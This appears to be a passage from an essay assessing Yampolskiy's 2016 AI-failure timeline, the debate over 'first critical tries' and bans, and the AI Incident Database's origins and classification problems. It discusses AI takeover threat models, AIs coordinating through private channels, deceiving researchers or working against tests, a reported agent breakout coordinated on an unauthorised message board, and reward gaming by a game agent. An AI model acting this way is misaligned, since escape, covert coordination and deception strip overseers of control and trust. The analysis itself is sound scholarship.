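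Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines the single attempt more precisely as the first time an AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. Carlsmith points out that a try can be critical without being very dangerous. For example, anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one chance to be right about whether it contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

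People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time by practising where the stakes are lower, as they did for the Moon landing. And there might never be a single AI that could take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, with good defences and widely shared power. He is less hopeful about preventing a situation where many AIs could take over together, because people will probably need some powerful AIs to restrain others, and that restraint would be gone if they all cooperated. People could deny the AIs private channels for coordinating, though he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents.

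Others expect useful warnings before that point. The AI researcher Sam Marks, quoted in a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, argues that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to learn. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy for early AGI that relies on catching and correcting bad motives, as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is sensible for systems that people can still correct, but the means of correction can also fail, as they did with Viking 1.

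*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely. It adds that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a threshold beyond which everything is lost. One reply is that even gradual progress eventually goes from failures people can study to failures that kill them, so they still have to use what they learned from the first kind to prevent the second.

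That rejoinder seems right, but it doesn't show how well the lessons will carry over. Carlsmith agrees that this is the central worry, especially if AIs work against the tests. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, and neither side has direct evidence from a superintelligence. A Lawfare review of the book says Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

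None of this supports Yampolskiy's stronger claim that control is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he considers none of the difficulties he discusses impossible to solve, given 100 years. For him, the danger comes from having to succeed on the first real attempt. If Yampolskiy is right, more attempts wouldn't help.

### Learning from failure

Yampolskiy begins his section on AI failures with the saying that people who cannot learn from history "are doomed to repeat it". Two sections later, he writes that with AGI "learning from failure is not an option". The two statements are consistent if he means that people should learn from narrow AI's failures while they are still survivable.

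But this reading creates a problem for Yampolskiy. The timeline is good evidence that AGI will fail only if the failures of narrow AI are informative about AGI, and in that case researchers can learn from them in stages, as Carlsmith hopes. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that learning that a kind of system tends to fail is easier than learning how to build one that won't, but he would then need to explain why the lessons that make narrow AI more reliable stop working later.

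People may also draw the wrong lesson from accidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that they need to build a stronger AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic.

In September 2026, Yampolskiy discussed a real accident, the Hugging Face breakout, on The Great Simplification. He described it as the work of thousands of agents over four months, although the podcast's notes, *Don’t Build Gods*, mention seven hundred agents coordinating on an unauthorised message board. He thought it confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape confinement, but he was more worried about whatever nobody had detected yet. He said he would have expected such an event to scare people out of building anything more capable, and found it "a bit annoying" that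 it hadn't. He also saw some hopeful signs, including a letter in which about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to make it possible to slow down.

### From practical advice to a ban

The 2016 paper's advice is more modest than its conclusion. Yampolskiy wants AI safety researchers to borrow from cybersecurity and software engineering, for example by testing components as they build them. He warns that it would be reckless to release an almost-finished superintelligence to volunteers who report the bugs, as developers do with other software. He also thinks a safety mechanism is useless unless it can withstand malicious people. He wants researchers to study how someone might build a malevolent AI, just as security experts publish details of attacks.

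Yampolskiy calls telling narrow projects apart from those that might produce AGI an open problem of fundamental importance, because only the latter must never fail. Telling them apart has become harder. A current language model can write software, translate a letter and answer medical questions without any redesign, so it isn't narrow by his definition, yet its failures have so far been survivable. He believes that narrow AI can deliver most of the benefits anyway. His favourite recent example is software that only predicts how proteins fold, which helps medical researchers.

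Yampolskiy suggests confining AGI, but expects this only to delay the trouble. Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain assumptions safety measures could make things worse. If an AI is sure to fail eventually, and stronger AIs do more damage, then a measure that postpones the failure also makes it more destructive, just as a better grip lets a climber who is bound to fall do so from higher up. Anyone who takes the Fundamental Theorem literally has to address this argument. The obvious response is to use the extra time to stop building more powerful systems.

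In 2016 Yampolskiy rejected a ban on building AGI. He saw no "conceivable way" to enforce one, because computers were getting cheaper and someone might build the first AGI in a garage. He also thought it undesirable to restrict technology as strictly as the Amish do. But ten years later he said on The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that "it has to be a permanent ban."

The change is more reasonable than it looks. He now says that only the United States and China can build the most advanced models, not someone in a garage. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on very large training runs. Scher concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless work from dangerous work, and if training becomes cheap enough, the risk of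 someone building a dangerous model in a garage will return.

Yampolskiy mainly counts on self-interest to bring about a ban. In an April 2026 interview (The Singju Post, 2026), he argued that neither the US president nor the Chinese Communist Party would want to create something that takes away their power. He expected China to be easier to persuade than many people assume. AI companies are harder to persuade because one that stops alone will lose its investors to a rival, so he wants governments to make them all stop together.

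His own theorem applies to this plan too, since a permanent ban is a security system that has to work forever. The best defence of a ban is that inspectors might find an illegal project and shut it down before it produces a superintelligence. But anyone who makes this defence accepts that a security system can fail without causing a catastrophe.

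## Reception, and the path to the AI Incident Database

Yampolskiy's list of failures spread more widely than the forecast he based on it. By the end of 2016, TechRepublic had included all six of his entries for that year in its top ten AI failures, along with suggestions from other experts. One addition was a beauty contest judged by AI. TechRepublic described the winners as all white, though Scott and Yampolskiy later wrote that one of the 44 had dark skin. TechRepublic also quoted Yampolskiy's joke that "Beauty is in the pattern recognizer", and by 2017 the contest was on his own list.

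### Later versions of the list

That 2017 list appeared in a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers. Yampolskiy advised companies to ask what could go wrong with an AI product before they adopt it, and to plan how to limit the damage. He gave twelve examples, all from 2015 and 2016. Nine came from the original timeline, and he moved Tay from the list to the main text as a warning.

Two of the three new examples fit Yampolskiy's old rules badly. In one, a game-playing program earned its reward without finishing the game. His 2016 paper had already described a simulated cyclist that did much the same thing in 1998, so this was not the first occurrence. In the other, a medical AI rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because such patients had done well after hospitals treated them more intensively. He dated this to 2015, when Rich Caruana and colleagues published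 a paper about it, but they were describing a research project from the 1990s.

The version in the journal *Foresight* came out online in November 2018 and in print in March 2019. Its list is much longer than the original, and Scott and Yampolskiy describe it as containing "several dozen failures". The additions include a smart smoke alarm (2014) and a New Zealand passport system (2016). According to The Inquirer's *New Zealand passport reader accuses Asian of having 'eyes closed'* (2016), the system rejected photos from a 22-year-old man, Richard Lee, nine times.

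A more important addition is the 1984 entry, on the program that matches new American doctors with hospitals. The original timeline had nothing between 1983 and 2010, which made the later rise look sudden. Yampolskiy found the 1984 case when he looked further, so at least part of the gap came from how he had searched.

The 2020 reprint in Mind Matters goes back to a shorter list of twenty entries: the original sixteen, the three new ones from the *Harvard Business Review* and a story-writing program from 1977. It still stops at 2016 and leaves out the 1984 case. Yampolskiy also remarked that the timeline points to the "AI Winter", a name for periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed. But the last of these was over by the mid-1990s, well before the gap in his list ends, and he had already begun to fill that gap in his own journal article.

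### Was it the first?

The journal article's abstract describes the work as "a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures" and "extremely valuable to AI Safety researchers". Some self-praise is normal because Emerald, which publishes *Foresight*, asks authors to state the originality and value of their work in the abstract, but the claim to be first is too strong.

Since 1985, the computer scientist Peter Neumann had edited the RISKS Digest, an online forum where readers report harm and near misses involving computers. It covers all computing, so Yampolskiy could fairly say that it is not a collection of AI failures. He could not fairly say the same of *Examples of AI's Behaving Badly*, a list that Stuart Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* cites that list in a footnote for further examples. In 2006, AI researchers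 had also held a symposium called "What Went Wrong and Why", which Yampolskiy cites in the Mind Matters version.

By the time the journal article appeared, the technology news site Synced had started its own yearly list. Synced's *2020 in Review* (2021) was the fourth in the series, so the first must date from about 2017. Yampolskiy's 2016 timeline came before that, and may well have been the first dated list to include both laboratory results and failures of commercial products.

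Scholars have written little about the timeline. Much of the detailed work that builds on it is by Yampolskiy and his co-authors, and direct published criticism is hard to find. Few people seem to have checked the list entry by entry, so the lack of criticism isn't evidence that it is sound. Yampolskiy later turned to other methods. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy used theories of industrial accidents to examine the conditions that make a system prone to failure, an approach that doesn't require a complete list of past cases.

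### A code for every failure

Before that, Scott and Yampolskiy tried to make the cases more useful by classifying them. Their 2019 scheme codes each failure on four dimensions to help organisations choose a response and assess risks during development. The table shows the options for each dimension and the codes for Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot.

| Dimension | Options | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural; for individuals, corporations or communities | CYS: social, for a community |
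| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | AA: accidental |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, or impossible | PS: with some difficulty |
| Lifecycle stage | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | LC/LD: concept or design |

Tay's codes mean that the bot changed how a group of people behaved, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, that Microsoft could have prevented it with some difficulty, and that the mistake arose when the company conceived or designed the bot.

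The second code is doubtful. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure *accidental* if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and *negligent* if somebody could have. Microsoft released a bot that learned from strangers on Twitter, and it isn't hard to foresee that some of them would be abusive. The code LC, for the concept stage, also suggests that the project may have been a bad idea from the start, which is hard to reconcile with an unforeseeable outcome. If Microsoft was right about a coordinated attack, Tay should also have the code for malice. The 2010 flash crash has both codes, because Scott and Yampolskiy thought malicious trades had contributed to it. They do warn that judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

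The scheme also lacks a measure of severity. Siri's misunderstanding of "call me an ambulance" and the death at the Volkswagen plant have the same consequence code, CIP (physical consequences for an individual), which Scott and Yampolskiy define as ranging from inconvenience to loss of life.

Scott and Yampolskiy also dropped most of the original timeline's rules. They included ordinary software faults, because these can resemble future AI failures, and a hardware flaw in Intel's chips, although they had put hardware outside the paper's scope. They included deliberate misuse, such as hacking rental scooters to display obscene messages. The list also has Chinese software that removes mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre from social media. That software works as its makers intended, so it doesn't fit the paper's own definition of failure, which is not performing an expected function. They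 included it because many Western observers would consider the result harmful. Harm soon became the main test for inclusion in the AI Incident Database too.

### How the list reached the database

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, led the project. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the search for the first cases began with a set of links from Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, who had worked at Google Brain. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, entered search terms based on these links into Google. Yoon opened any link in the first three pages of results that looked relevant, kept those with good information about the event, and added other incidents found in the process. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved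 no real harm.

The AI Incident Database opened with more than 1,000 reports. Its first entry, *Incident 1*, is about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. McGregor (2021) credits that entry to Yampolskiy in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. *Incident 1* matches the timeline's 2015 entry on a content filter.

At least eleven of the sixteen timeline entries have incident pages in the AI Incident Database. The General Problem Solver, Eurisko, Siri's ambulance mistake, the phantom objects and AlphaGo's lost game don't seem to have pages of their own. None of these five is known to have hurt anyone, and several were research results, so Yoon's exclusions would explain why they don't have pages.

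The timeline's factual errors remained in the database despite the exclusions. The Volkswagen death has a page, although the database's coders found no AI in the robot. The superweapons in *Elite Dangerous* also have a page, titled "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game", although an ordinary programming error caused them. One of the eleven reports on that page is TechRepublic's top ten, which drew on Yampolskiy's list. His *Harvard Business Review* article is also one of the nine reports on the beauty contest. Anyone judging how well supported an incident is by its number of reports should exclude those that only repeat a list.

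The 2016 paper is the database's precursor in the sense that some of the database's first cases came from Yampolskiy's collecting. McGregor thanks him first among the people who submitted incidents. But the direct source was probably a later, longer version of his list. Early pages in the database cover the doctor-matching program (AI Incident Database's *Incident 42*), the smoke alarm and the passport system, which are all in the journal article but not in the 2016 paper. McGregor cites the journal article and the 2019 classification as examples of research that uses case studies, but does not cite the 2016 preprint.

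Yampolskiy's list was one of several sources for the database, which he did not design. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* thanks several people who had kept informal lists, including Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, as well as a group at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Olsson's cases include the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and a camera that flagged a Chinese businesswoman for jaywalking after detecting her face on the side of a bus.

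### What the database changed

McGregor modeled the database on records kept in aviation and computer security. American aviation authorities keep searchable records of accidents and near misses, which McGregor partly credits for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. In computer security, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software flaw a permanent number. It had about 141,000 entries in 2020. With a shared number, a security company, a journalist and a software maker can confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

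The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number for the same reason, and gathers many reports under it. Tay is Incident 6, with 28 reports according to the database's *Taybot* page. McGregor wanted several reports because people often disagree about what happened, including how much to blame the technology and how much to blame people for the Boeing crashes. More reports also give the search engine more words to match. Someone planning a translation feature could search for "translate" and find the case in which police arrested a man after Facebook turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Yampolskiy's timeline gives each case one line and usually one link, so a reader is unlikely to notice a dispute.

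The largest change from the timeline was to select cases by harm rather than failure. According to slides from the AI Incident Database, its founders rejected the words "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because these don't cover intended harms. The database can therefore include a deepfake scam in which the software worked perfectly. It also now includes cases where the dispute is mostly about people's decisions. The database's *AI-enabled decision support systems* lists 44 reports for Incident 1375, which concerns a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police after ChatGPT flagged the suspect's violent chats. This case is clearly worth recording, but Yampolskiy's definition would exclude it if the flagging worked.

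McGregor also let any organisation add its own *taxonomy*, a set of categories for labelling incidents, instead of imposing a single classification. The taxonomies don't have to agree. The two main ones are CSET's, which covers types of harm, and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which covers technical causes. Scott and Yampolskiy's codes are not among them. The MIT AI Risk Repository later added its own taxonomy.

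### Scale and press coverage

The database had about 1,500 incidents by mid-2026, and its editors were still publishing roundups that August. The database's *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, about 60% of the total. McGregor had complained that each of the earlier lists represented one person's view of AI failures. The database uses written guidelines and accepts submissions from anyone, so it is much less personal than a list made from Facebook suggestions, but its contents still depend heavily on what one editor finds.

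They also depend on what journalists report. American law requires airlines to report accidents, but no such rule existed for AI when the database started. Its collection notes therefore warn that it represents "public incidents" and not everything known within the industry.

A larger collection doesn't necessarily solve this. The OECD's news-based monitor had about 14,030 incidents and hazards in March 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry was a criminal case against three people accused of smuggling AI servers to China. That may be a serious crime, but it doesn't belong in a count of AI failures because no AI system went wrong.

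### Why incidents are hard to classify

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 paper by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes four recurring problems. The first is determining when an incident took place. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The doctor-matching program is also difficult to date. Yampolskiy dates it to 1984 and the database to April 1996, so the same case would appear at different points on a graph of failures over time.

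Editors must also decide whether a popular chatbot that makes the same kind of mistake with thousands of people has caused one incident or thousands. Yampolskiy faced the same question because he listed only first occurrences, and the editors have proposed a test that could answer it. A new event is a *variant* of an old incident if it has the same causes, produces similar harm and involves the same AI systems. By that test, a biased sentencing program and a biased photo program are separate incidents, which is how Yampolskiy counted them.

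Some harms are spread so thinly that no individual victim can be identified. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of an election. Paeth and colleagues think it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though the effect on society could be serious. They include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others.

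The last problem is missing information. Editors working from news stories rarely know how a system worked internally, and companies may not know either if they kept poor logs. AI caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, which is often impossible to check. The database's current definition reflects this by requiring only an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which should help with cases that never reach the press, but Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to stay missing even when reporting is compulsory.

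The GMF taxonomy comes closest to addressing Yampolskiy's original question of what went wrong in the system itself. Its coders label each technical cause as known or possible and quote the passage that supports the label. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, coders had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents. It doesn't suit deepfakes and other malicious uses, where there may be no technical failure to explain.
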